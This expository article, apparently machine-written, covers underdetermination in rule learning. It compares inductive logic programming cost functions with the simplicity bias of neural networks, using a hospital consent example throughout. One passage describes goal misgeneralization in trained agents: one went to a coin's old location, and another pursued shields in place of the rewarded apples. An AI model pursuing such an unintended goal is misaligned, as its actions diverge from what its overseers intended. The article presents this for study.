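# Underspecification in Neural Networks and Underdetermination in Symbolic Rule Induction

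## How several rules can fit the same examples

A program that learns from examples has to handle cases outside those examples, but a finite set of examples usually fits many rules that give different answers for the new cases. Philosophers call this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. In machine learning, it arises both for programs that write out logical rules and for neural networks, which store what they learn as a large collection of numbers. In both, something besides the examples has to determine which rule the program learns.

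Suppose a hospital wants an assistant program to learn when a medical procedure is permissible. The hospital records two yes-or-no facts about each case and gives the program three kinds of case, each labeled as permissible or not.

| Patient consents | Family consents | Answer in the examples | "Permitted if both consent" | "Permitted if the two agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | permitted | permitted | permitted |
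| yes | no | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| no | yes | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| no | no | (none) | forbidden | permitted |

Both rules fit all three examples the assistant has received. They differ only when neither party consents, in which case the second rule permits the procedure anyway. A human reader easily fills in the last row because they know what consent is for, but the three examples don't contain that knowledge.

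### Counting the rules that remain

A hypothesis, in what follows, is a rule, program or function that assigns an answer to every possible case. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2^n possible combinations, and since each combination can take either answer, there are 2^(2^n) complete labelings. Every combination that appears in the examples fixes one answer. If the examples cover m combinations, the other 2^n − m answers stay free, and the number of labelings that still fit is

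2^(2^n − m).

In the consent case, n is 2 and m is 3, which leaves 2^1 = 2 labelings. These are the two rules in the table. Rewording a rule does not add to the count, so "forbidden unless both consent" and "permitted if both consent" are the same hypothesis. Rival hypotheses have to fit the observed examples equally well and disagree on some other case.

The number of labelings that fit the examples grows quickly as inputs are added. If the hospital also records whether the case is an emergency, and none of the three examples was an emergency, then n is 3 and 2^5 = 32 labelings fit. The extra column multiplies the candidates by sixteen, although the evidence about consent is the same as before. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of 7 yes-or-no inputs. This leaves 2^64 labelings,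 roughly 2 × 10^19, that fit every training example. Each new combination added to the examples halves that number, so only one labeling remains when the examples cover all 128 combinations and leave none to predict.

The formula assumes that the recorded facts fully determine the answer and that the examples contain no mistakes. Errors in the labels leave even more possible hypotheses, because those that get a few examples wrong can no longer be ruled out.

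Underdetermination means that the evidence does not single out one hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping example. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, they can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The entry separates this "contrastive" form, in which several theories fit the same evidence, from a "holist" form, in which a failed prediction does not show which of many assumptions to give up. The consent case is contrastive. It is also what the entry calls transient, because one labeled example in which neither party consents would end the underdetermination.

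Underdetermination is permanent when theories make the same predictions about everything observable, because no new data could then favor one over another, as Marius Baumann explains in the chapter *Underdetermination in Science*. The book, Baumann (2025), extends the idea to ethics, where considered judgments about particular cases may not settle the choice between moral theories. Baumann is especially interested in theories that reach the same verdicts and differ only in how they explain them. The two consent rules are easier to choose between because they give opposite verdicts on an actual kind of patient. Someone has to think of asking about that patient, which is easy with four rows and much harder with 128.

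### Why every learner needs a bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. Every learner needs one, and "bias" here does not imply unfairness.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show why with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features (temperature, color, smell) give eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six and must predict whether the other two are tasty, which leaves four possible labelings. Any prediction is right about both bowls under one labeling, about exactly one bowl under two, and about neither under the fourth, so its average error across the four is one half. This is true whether the learner uses a careful statistical method, flips a coin, or always bets against the pattern so far. In the consent case, either answer for the fourth row is right under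 one surviving rule and wrong under the other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald take such results, the "no-free-lunch" theorems, to show that no method that works from data alone succeeds in every situation, so any mechanical procedure from data to conclusions has some inductive bias. They reject the stronger reading, which some have adopted, that all learning algorithms are equally good. The average is one half only because it gives every labeling the same probability, which they argue amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Mingard and colleagues include in their comparison a learner with no preferences, which picks at random among the functions that fit the 64 training cases. On the other 64 cases, it does no better than chance.

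A bias therefore helps only to the extent that it suits the world. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *7.6 Limitations*, write that learning is possible because not all functions are equally likely to be true. The most common bias, they say, is to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits, but what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. In the consent case, suppose the hospital's form recorded "patient consents" and "patient and family agree" instead of the two separate consents. The information would be the same, but "permitted if the two agree" would now take one condition and "permitted if both consent" would take two. Muhlstein (2020) argues in *The Relativity of Induction* that no description language is privileged, so no notion of simplicity is either. Poole and Mackworth are less concerned, because languages have evolved to be useful and people often choose representations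 that make simple hypotheses good ones. That seems a fair defense of ordinary vocabularies, though it gives no guarantee for a particular hospital's form.

### Two kinds of learner

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the learning of logical rules from positive and negative examples together with supplied background knowledge, meaning the facts and predicates that fix the vocabulary of the rules. In the set-up that Cropper and Dumančić (2020) describe in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, the background knowledge for the consent case would list who consented in each of the three cases, and the system would treat anything unlisted as false. The positive examples would contain the first case and the negative examples the other two. The system then searches the rules it can build from this vocabulary for a hypothesis that, together with the background knowledge, implies as many positive and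 as few negative examples as possible. It might return

`permitted(A) :- patient_consents(A), family_consents(A).`

which reads: A is permitted if the patient consents in A and the family consents in A. To express the agreement rule, the system would need a second line, covering cases where neither consents, and that line needs the word "not". Many choices of this sort fall under what Cropper and Dumančić call language bias, restrictions on the form a hypothesis may take. If the user forbids "not" and supplies no predicate for refusal or agreement, the agreement rule drops out before the search begins. Where several hypotheses survive, ILP systems choose by a stated criterion, most often the shortest rule.

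A neural network does the same task using arithmetic. It turns each case into numbers, say 1 for consent and 0 for refusal, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this through several layers, and the user reads the final output as "permitted" or "forbidden". The weights start at random values set by the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the examples, shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The trained network gives an answer for all four rows, including the one missing from the examples. No line of text states that answer, and the direct way to find it is to run the network on the fourth case. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain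 in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of the weights can both do well in training and behave differently afterwards, and that which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting weights.

### The limits of held-out accuracy

Developers usually test a trained network on held-out data, a random portion set aside before training so that it comes from the same distribution as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing among them.

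Underspecification and underdetermination are closely related, but underdetermination is a relation between evidence and hypotheses, whoever is learning, while underspecification is a property of a pipeline and concerns what that pipeline could return. An ILP system with a fixed search order and a fixed way of breaking ties returns the same rule every time for the same examples, no matter how many other rules fit them. Underspecification is harmless when the possible predictors behave alike wherever people use them. It causes problems when they behave differently under distribution shift, a difference between the cases met in training and those met in use.

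Held-out accuracy does not reveal this. If the hospital's records contain no cases in which neither party consents, the held-out portion contains none either, and the two consent rules get identical scores on a test set of any size. The problem is nearly as bad when such cases are rare. If one record in a thousand is of this kind, a test set of a thousand records has a better than one-in-three chance of containing none, and a single such record would move the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

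Mathematical guarantees about held-out performance have the same limit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, note that two predictors can both fit the training data and receive comparable guarantees for the training distribution yet disagree elsewhere, because the guarantees cover only that distribution. In one of their examples, the intended rule accepts any string made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. The training strings have at most four symbols, and the only strings that short that qualify are 01 and 0011. A rule that accepts just those two is therefore correct on the whole training set but wrongly rejects 000111.

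They also measured the effect in trained models. Two versions of a small language model learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. At each step, one read the entire written-out calculation and the other read only the current subproblem. On the longest held-out calculations within the training range, both scored 99.6%. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the version that read only the subproblem scored 99.3% and the other scored 24.5%. This shows that models with equal held-out scores can differ widely on other inputs, although it is not quite a case of one pipeline returning two predictors, since the two versions received different inputs.

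### Data that favor the wrong rule, and data that fit both

A learner can end up with the wrong rule for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is that the wrong rule fits the data better. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate predictor on such photographs has to use the ink. The ink will be missing in a clinic where the network helps to make the diagnosis. The same failure would occur in the consent example if a hospital's records marked family-only consent as "permitted" because staff had deferred to relatives. A learner that required both consents would then lose accuracy, and collecting more records of the same kind would only confirm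 the wrong rule.

In the second case, the right rule fits the examples as well as the wrong one, as in the three original consent examples, where every label is correct. Only in this case, the learner's way of choosing between rival hypotheses decides the outcome, and preferring the right rule does not lower held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues offer a rough way to tell the two failures apart. If a wrong rule fits the data better, identically trained predictors should share the same defect. If both rules fit equally well, the predictors may go wrong in different ways or only some of the time. A shared defect does not prove that the wrong rule fits better, however, since a strong bias could lead every run to the same wrong rule even when the data allow the right one.

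AI safety researchers make a similar distinction for systems that pursue goals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes specification gaming, where the reward or training data are flawed, from goal misgeneralization, where a system learns an unintended goal that is consistent with its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so going to that place earned the same reward as collecting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

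In real cases, rival rules often fit the examples almost equally well, rather than exactly equally well. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Only apples earned a reward, so the training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, but an agent that valued shields for their own sake would still have done well over 25 steps. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps, so that they included stretches without monsters, removed the problem.

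## The case for choosing the shortest rule explicitly

When several rules fit the examples, many ILP researchers want a readable formula to decide among them. The user writes a formula that scores every candidate rule, and a solver finds a candidate with the lowest score. A user who dislikes the result can change the formula and run the search again. The score is usually the rule's length, or its length combined with its errors. If such a system returns "permitted if both consent", a reader can check exactly why the solver chose that rule over the others, whereas nobody can read the equivalent reason off a trained network's weights.

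Older ILP systems only partly fit this description. Aleph, for example, builds a hypothesis one rule at a time and uses the cost to guide each step, so the finished set of rules may not have the lowest possible cost. *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2025) describes the ability to find the lowest-cost hypothesis overall as a major recent advance. According to the paper, two systems with this ability should in theory return the same hypothesis, or at least hypotheses with the same cost, if they have the same restrictions and data and enough time.

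### The learning problem

Hocquette and Cropper define the input to an ILP system as a triple (E, B, H). E contains the positive and negative examples, B is the background knowledge, and H is the hypothesis space, meaning every program the system may consider. A cost function gives each program in H a number, and a program h is optimal if

cost(h) ≤ cost(h′) for every h′ in H.

"Optimal" therefore means cheapest on the training examples. It does not mean correct on new cases.

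A program's size is the number of literals in it, counting each rule's conclusion and conditions. "Permitted if both consent" has one conclusion and two conditions, so its size is 3. Suppose the hospital supplies only the two consent predicates, forbids "not", and requires every rule to have at least one condition. Three rules are then possible (patient consents, family consents, both consent), and they can be combined into seven programs, plus an empty program that permits nothing.

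A person could check eight programs by hand, but realistic problems are far larger. One experiment in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) had a space of about 10^16 possible rules, not counting the ways to combine them.

### How Popper finds the smallest program

Cropper and Morel named their system Popper, after the philosopher Karl Popper, because it learns from refuted hypotheses. The original version repeats three steps, and later versions add a fourth.

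In the generate step, a constraint solver produces a program that the language bias allows, trying smaller programs first. In the test step, Popper runs the program on the examples. If the program fails, the constrain step rules out other programs that must fail for the same reason. A program that accepts a negative example is too general, and any more general program will accept that example too. A program that misses a positive example is too specific, and any more specific program will also miss it.

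On the three consent examples, Popper might first try "permitted if the patient consents", which has size 2. This wrongly permits the case where the family refuses. Adding rules can only permit more cases, so Popper discards every program that adds rules to this one but keeps the stricter versions. "Permitted if the family consents" fails in the same way. At size 3, Popper reaches "permitted if both consent", which fits all three examples.

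Cropper and Morel give the example of a program that finds the last letter of a word. The positive examples are *laura* with the answer *a* and *penelope* with the answer *e*. The negative examples are *emma* with *m* and *james* with *e*. Popper first tries "the first letter", which gets both positive examples wrong. It then tries "the second letter", which happens to be right for both *laura* and *penelope*. Only the *emma* example rules it out. Popper later tries "reverse the word and take the first letter", which fits all four examples.

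The combine step helps when the answer needs several rules. Popper saves each small program that accepts at least one positive example and no negative ones. A second solver then looks for the smallest collection of saved programs that together accept every positive example. This is a MaxSAT problem, in which the solver must satisfy hard constraints while minimizing the total weight of the soft constraints it breaks. Here, selecting a saved program adds its size to that total. When Popper finds a complete solution of size s, it restricts the search to programs of at most s − 1 literals and continues until none remain. Recursive programs can accept more cases together than they do separately, so Popper doesn't combine them this way, and the generate step has to produce them whole.

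Cropper and Morel prove that the three-step version returns a smallest solution if one exists. Popper tries programs in order of size, so it could miss the smallest solution only by wrongly discarding it. The two kinds of pruning above remove only programs that fail. A third kind removes some working programs, but never a smallest one. If a program accepts no positive example, it adds nothing useful to a larger program whose rules don't depend on one another, so deleting it from the larger program leaves a smaller one that still works. The proof assumes that every program in the space eventually stops running, whereas in practice Popper cuts off slow programs with a time limit. Hocquette and Cropper state the same guarantee for the four-step version, where the search ends only once nothing smaller is left.

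Later work has made the exact search much faster. *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* (Cropper and Cerna, 2025) presents Reducer, a system built on Popper that cuts learning times by up to 99% while maintaining accuracy. Reducer skips rules with redundant conditions, such as "odd and an integer", and rules with a condition that excludes none of the negative examples. For instance, if no negative example is a number above 9, "less than 10" is pointless in the rule "odd and less than 10".

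Deleting the condition is sound under the stated objective, because it shortens the rule without adding errors. But "odd" and "odd and less than 10" disagree about 11, and the examples don't show which is right. The same would happen at the hospital if every recorded case had a doctor's signature. A rule requiring the signature would be one literal longer and no more accurate on those cases, so a learner that minimizes size would leave the requirement out.

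### Two costs for the consent rule

One common cost puts errors first and size second. A false positive is a negative example that the program accepts, and a false negative is a positive example that it misses. The cost is the pair

(false positives + false negatives, size),

and size matters only between programs with equally many errors. The other cost adds everything together:

false positives + false negatives + size.

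This is a simple version of minimum description length (MDL), the principle of minimizing the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data encoded using it. The number of errors stands in for the second part, since reconstructing the labels from the rule requires a list of its exceptions. The errors-first cost allows any number of extra literals to fit one mislabeled case, whereas this version of MDL allows at most one extra literal per error removed.

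Suppose the hospital has k examples of each of the three kinds of case in the original table, all correctly labeled.

| Program | Errors | Size | MDL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules (permits nothing) | k | 0 | k |
| Patient consents | k | 2 | k + 2 |
| Family consents | k | 2 | k + 2 |
| Both consent | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Either consents (two rules) | 2k | 4 | 2k + 4 |

The errors-first cost selects "both consent" as soon as there is one example of each kind. MDL selects the program with no rules when there are one or two examples of each kind, ties between the two programs at three, and selects "both consent" from four onwards. Hocquette and Cropper also found that MDL performs poorly with few positive examples, because there is too little data for a rule to compress. Whether this is a fault depends on how reliable the labels are. If labels are often wrong, a single approved procedure is weak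 evidence for any rule, but if the hospital has checked every label, MDL discards good information.

The language bias had already excluded the agreement rule, so rule length did not determine what happens when neither party consents. Adding a predicate for refusal or agreement would make that rule a candidate again.

### Changing the preference

Counting one literal as equal to one error is a convention, and Hocquette and Cropper note that other encodings are possible. They extended Popper to accept seven cost functions, some of which rank one kind of error above the other. In the consent example, a false positive means operating on someone without the required consent, so a hospital might well want to minimize false positives first. It could do this by changing the formula, without collecting new data.

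Users can also penalize some kinds of rule more than others. Schüller and Benz (2017), in *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation*, describe a system called Inspire that can add penalties for negated conditions, for variables that appear only once in a rule's conditions, and for predicates the system has invented. It starts with rules that have low penalties and raises the limit until it finds a suitable hypothesis. They entered it in a competition to learn which moves were legal in a grid world, with 30 seconds per problem, and it predicted 46% of the test cases correctly. In their later experiments, different penalty settings led to significantly different scores. Users therefore have to choose the settings well, and the examples alone may not show which are best.

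Instead of choosing prices by hand, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, derive them from probabilities. Their cost is the number of bits needed to send first the hypothesis h and then the examples E to someone who already has the background knowledge:

−log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h).

In their worked example, the background knowledge lists which of the numbers 0 to 9 are prime, even or odd. The numbers 2 and 5 are positive examples and 3 is a negative one. The hypothesis "prime" wrongly accepts 3. Naming the predicate "prime" takes 2 bits, because 4 of the 16 background facts are about primes and −log₂(4/16) = 2. The more common predicate "even" would take about 1.4 bits, so more general predicates get shorter codes. Stating how reliable the rule is and how many examples it accepts brings the hypothesis to 12.1 bits. The examples take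 another 5.4, for a total of 17.5.

MDL and minimum message length can select very different programs when all the examples are positive. A program that accepts everything then makes no errors and is as small as a program with any rules can be, so MDL selects it. For example, if a hospital kept records only of approved procedures, MDL would select a rule approving every procedure. Minimum message length penalizes that program, because a rule that accepts a huge number of possible cases does little to help the receiver identify the few in the data. Using an approximation of their message-length cost, Sharma and colleagues improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, by 9.2 percentage points over MDL on positive-only data and by 25.9 points on negative-only data. They found no significant difference on 30 ordinary tasks. Their system no longer guarantees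 an optimal program, and the user must specify the rules' expected accuracy in advance.

### What a short rule guarantees

There is also a mathematical argument for short rules, often called the Occam bound. Suppose that someone has given every possible rule a codeword in bits before seeing the data, and that no codeword is the beginning of another. Draw m examples independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all of them and has a codeword of L bits satisfies

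error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where "error" is the chance that the rule is wrong about a new case from the same distribution.

A rule that is wrong about a fraction ε of cases fits m random examples by luck with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The proof assigns each rule a share of the allowed failure probability δ, equal to δ × 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most δ because no codeword is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−εm) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the bound.

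For a 20-bit rule, 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 13.9 + 3.0, so the error is at most about 3.4%. For a 40-bit rule that fits the same examples, the limit is about 6.1%.

The bound holds for any code fixed in advance. A code that gave "permitted if the two agree" 5 bits and "permitted if both consent" 40 bits would be just as valid, and the agreement rule would then have the better guarantee, at about 1.3%. The argument works because only a few rules can have short codewords, so it is unlikely that one of them would fit 500 examples by luck. It does not depend on whether people find the rule simple, and it gives no reason to prefer one code to another.

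The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose both consent rules have 20-bit codewords and fit 500 records, each with consent from at least one party. The 3.4% limit then applies to each rule. Since the rules disagree only when neither party consents, the two limits together imply that such cases make up at most about 6.7% of the distribution. If the hospital then opens a trauma unit, where many patients arrive unconscious and without relatives, these cases could become common and the bound would no longer apply.

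### Ties and the order of examples

A learner that minimizes cost exactly still has to choose when several programs share the lowest cost. Suppose the hospital's records include only cases in which the patient and family gave the same answer. "Permitted if the patient consents" and "permitted if the family consents" both have size 2 and make no errors, but they give opposite answers whenever the two disagree. No cost based only on errors and size can separate them. Popper returns whichever one its solver proposes first, and because it then accepts only smaller programs, the user never sees the other. The last-letter example would have ended the same way without *emma*. "The second letter" and "reverse the word and take the first letter" both have three literals, and Popper tried the wrong one first. A solver can instead list all the tied programs if the user asks.

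In some systems the order of the examples matters too. Cropper and Morel describe a common method, used by Aleph among others, in which the system picks a positive example that its rules don't yet cover and searches for a rule based on it. A different starting example can lead to a different set of rules. Metagol, another ILP system, can return a different consistent program when the user reorders the examples. Inspire learns from one example at a time, checks each hypothesis against all the examples, and changes its answer only if the score improves, so the earlier of two tied hypotheses stays. Schüller and Benz identify learning from single examples as a major reason for Inspire's wrong predictions. If a learner always finds a program with the best possible score, reordering the examples can't change that score, though it might change which of the tied programs the user receives.

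### GenEth and the choice of ethical principles

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) uses ILP to learn ethical principles from ethicists' judgments, which it collects through a dialogue. For each case, an ethicist says which of two actions is preferable and scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. GenEth subtracts one action's scores from the other's. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to find a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale, so the vocabulary grows as cases are added.

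In the main example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control. The two actions differ only by 2 points on respect for the driver's autonomy.

A GenEth principle is a list of alternatives, each of which sets minimum differences between two actions on some of the duties. One action is at least as good as another if the differences meet all the minimums in any one alternative. GenEth starts with every minimum as low as possible, so all actions rank equally. It then raises the minimums until no action that the ethicist judged worse than another still ranks as at least as good. If the raised minimums exclude a correct verdict, GenEth adds another alternative and repeats the process.

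After the first case, the principle requires an autonomy difference of at least −1. A minimum of 0, 1 or 2 would fit that case equally well in a principle of the same length. GenEth uses −1 because Anderson and Anderson want a "most general specification", which gives verdicts on more untested cases. They do not state a length criterion. GenEth adds an alternative only when it needs one, which limits the length of its principles, but it does not search for the shortest one.

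The principle it learned from six driving cases shows the difference. One action is at least as good as another if, compared with the other, it has any of the following:

- at least +1 on staying in lane
- at least +1 on preventing collisions
- at least +1 on preventing harm to people
- at least +1 on keeping to the speed limit and at least −1 on preventing harm
- at least −1 on each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm

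Only one of the six cases involves a difference in preventing collisions. In that case, a bale of hay lies ahead and another vehicle is close behind, and taking control also scores 4 points higher on preventing harm. The third alternative already covers this case, so deleting the second would leave a shorter principle that still fits all six, and a learner that minimized size would do so. The two principles disagree about a collision that endangers nobody, if the only drawback of preventing it is the driver's loss of autonomy. Under GenEth's principle, taking control and leaving the driver in control are equally good, while under the shorter one, leaving the driver in control is better.

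General principles can also go badly wrong. After four cases, GenEth's principle had a clause for collisions but none for a gain in preventing harm. In a case the ethicist later added, a person stands in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. The scores for that case differ on harm but not on collisions, so the four-case principle would have left the driver in control. The later cases corrected this.

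Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles in four domains by asking five ethicists 28 questions. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers (88%). One of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so only about eleven tested the principles on new cases.

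## The case that neural networks already prefer simple functions

An ordinary neural network is trained without an explicit penalty for complexity. Training lowers the error on the examples, and any two functions that fit the examples perfectly have the same error. Large networks can represent nearly all the functions that fit, most of which predict badly, yet training usually finds one that predicts well. One explanation is that most settings of the weights produce simple functions, so training is likely to find a simple one. If so, the way weights translate into functions already favors simplicity, much as the ILP user's formula does.

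### What random weights produce

Researchers can measure the preference without any training. They draw all the weights at random, record the network's output on every possible input, and repeat with new weights. The share of draws that produce a function f is its prior probability, P(f).

The consent case has four inputs. If we list the answers in the order neither, family only, patient only, both, then "permitted if both consent" is the string 0001 and "permitted if the two agree" is 1001. The prior assigns a probability to each of the 16 possible strings. A network with no hidden layers can't produce 1001 with any weights, so its prior gives the agreement rule a probability of zero. This has the same effect as an ILP user forbidding "not". Networks with hidden layers can produce both rules, and we have to measure how often they produce each one.

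Mingard and colleagues measured the prior for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs by drawing the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times. Each function is a string of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs. The functions' probabilities lay close to a curve on which the most common function takes about 1% of the draws and the hundredth most common about 0.01%. If every string were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, and repeats would almost never occur.

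The common functions were the simple ones. The ideal measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Mingard and colleagues approximated it with Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads through a string and adds an entry to a dictionary whenever it meets a new pattern. For a string of length n, their measure is

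K = log₂(n) × (entries reading forwards + entries reading backwards) / 2,

except that a string of all 0s or all 1s gets log₂(n), which is 7 when n is 128. The most complex strings they sampled scored 179. The prior then follows

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. Each extra unit of complexity divides the maximum probability by 2^a.

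The formula comes from an argument about computers. If a computer runs random bits as a program, a particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^−L, so outputs with short programs appear far more often than outputs that need long ones. Random weights are loosely like a random program. This analogy doesn't prove that networks must obey the formula, but the sampled functions are consistent with it.

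The formula also sets only an upper limit on how often a function appears, and networks produce some simple, easily compressed functions far less often than that limit allows. In their supplement, Mingard and colleagues give an example with five inputs, the string 1001 repeated eight times, which never appeared in 100 million draws. This is the agreement rule from the hospital, which is true when the last two facts agree, whatever the other three are. The networks also generalized less well when they had to learn it from 16 of the 32 cases. They didn't have this trouble with 0011 repeated eight times, which copies a single fact.

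### How strong the preference has to be

A mild preference for simple functions would not be enough to make a random network likely to compute one, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 are collectively 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as functions of complexity 20, even though each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one.

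Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the preference. Their networks used tanh, an S-shaped function, between layers. When the random starting weights of such a network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and two cases that differ in a single fact can end up with unrelated answers. They prove in the supplement that every function becomes equally likely in the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and very large weights. In the experiment, they varied the weight scale from 1 to 8. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function at a scale of 8, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex functions.

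They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases, stopping as soon as a network got all 64 right, and tested them on the rest. They used 1,000 random initializations for each target function. On simple targets, networks with a weight scale of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a scale of 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. At scale 1, the function that training reached most often was typically simpler than the target, while at scale 8 the networks typically reached functions more complex than the target.

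This is good evidence that the preference matters, because the data, the layers and the training method stayed the same. Larger starting weights could also have changed how training proceeds, however. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without using gradient descent at all. For a training set S and any function f that fits it perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

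where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. If random weights produce one rival hypothesis ten times as often as another, it therefore stays ten times as likely after both have fitted the examples. Using an approximate version of this calculation, they predicted how complex the learned functions would be, and the predictions captured the main trends at both weight scales and for several sizes of training set.

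The Occam bound from the previous section also works with this prior. A function with prior probability P(f) counts as a rule with a codeword of log₂(1/P(f)) bits. If random weights produce a function once in a thousand draws and it fits all 64 examples, the bound limits its error to about 15% at δ = 0.05. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the limit would be 143%, which is no constraint because error can't exceed 100%. The bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, so it can't show that the world is simple.

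Even with this preference, the 1,000 runs reached many different functions that fit the training cases. Each run in the main experiment had its own random set of 64 training cases, which would account for some of the variety, but the supplement reports a similar spread when every run used the same 64 cases. The prior makes complex functions unlikely but leaves many fairly simple ones, which can still give different outputs for a particular case.

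Results on images also support this view, though less conclusively. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small color photographs, larger weight scales and more layers led to more errors on new images. Random networks with those settings also produced more complex functions. But the image problems were too big for the full calculation, so the argument for images relies on the similarity between these results and the Boolean ones.

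### Whether the preference comes from the weights or from training

If simple functions win because they occupy more of the space of possible weights, then drawing weights at random until a network fits the examples should work about as well as gradient descent. Tests of this "volume hypothesis" had given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that randomly drawn networks generalized worse than trained ones, while estimates made with a method from molecular dynamics mostly supported the hypothesis.

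In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the negative result came from at most 32 training examples and the positive ones from much larger sets. They built image classifiers in which every weight could take only two values, so a network with N weights had 2^N possible settings. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the settings that fit all the training images reached each level of test accuracy. Drawing one of these settings at random would almost certainly give the accuracy level with the most settings. Across three architectures, two datasets and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, the advantage of gradient descent over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew.

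Gradient descent therefore seems to contribute a useful preference of its own when examples are scarce, and the architecture accounts for more of the result when they are plentiful. Pakman and colleagues also point out that a function's large volume in weight space is a poor basic explanation for why it generalizes. Whether a function generalizes well depends on the target, so no network's weight settings can mostly produce functions that generalize on every task. They can mostly produce simple functions, which generalize when the target is simple.

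### Why slowly varying patterns come first

Gradient descent's own bias toward simple functions is easier to analyze mathematically. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "spectral bias" for the tendency of deep networks to learn low-frequency functions first, those that vary slowly across the inputs.

The derivation applies to very wide networks, in which each weight moves so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Let e_t be the list of errors on the training examples after t steps, and let J be a table of derivatives showing how each weight affects the output on each example. With a squared-error loss and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηJᵀe_t. The outputs change by J times that amount, so

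e_(t+1) = e_t − ηJJᵀe_t = (I − ηΘ)e_t, where Θ = JJᵀ.

Θ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples measures how much a step that corrects one of them changes the output on the other. Since Θ is symmetric, the errors can be split into independent components, its eigenvectors, and Θ simply multiplies component i by a number λ_i, its eigenvalue. Each step therefore multiplies the error in that component by 1 − ηλ_i, and after t steps

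e_i(t) = (1 − ηλ_i)^t e_i(0).

With η = 0.5, a component with λ = 1 keeps 0.5^100 of its error after 100 steps, which is effectively nothing. A component with λ = 0.01 keeps 0.995^100, or about 61%. The error falls below 1% after 7 steps for the first component and after 919 for the second.

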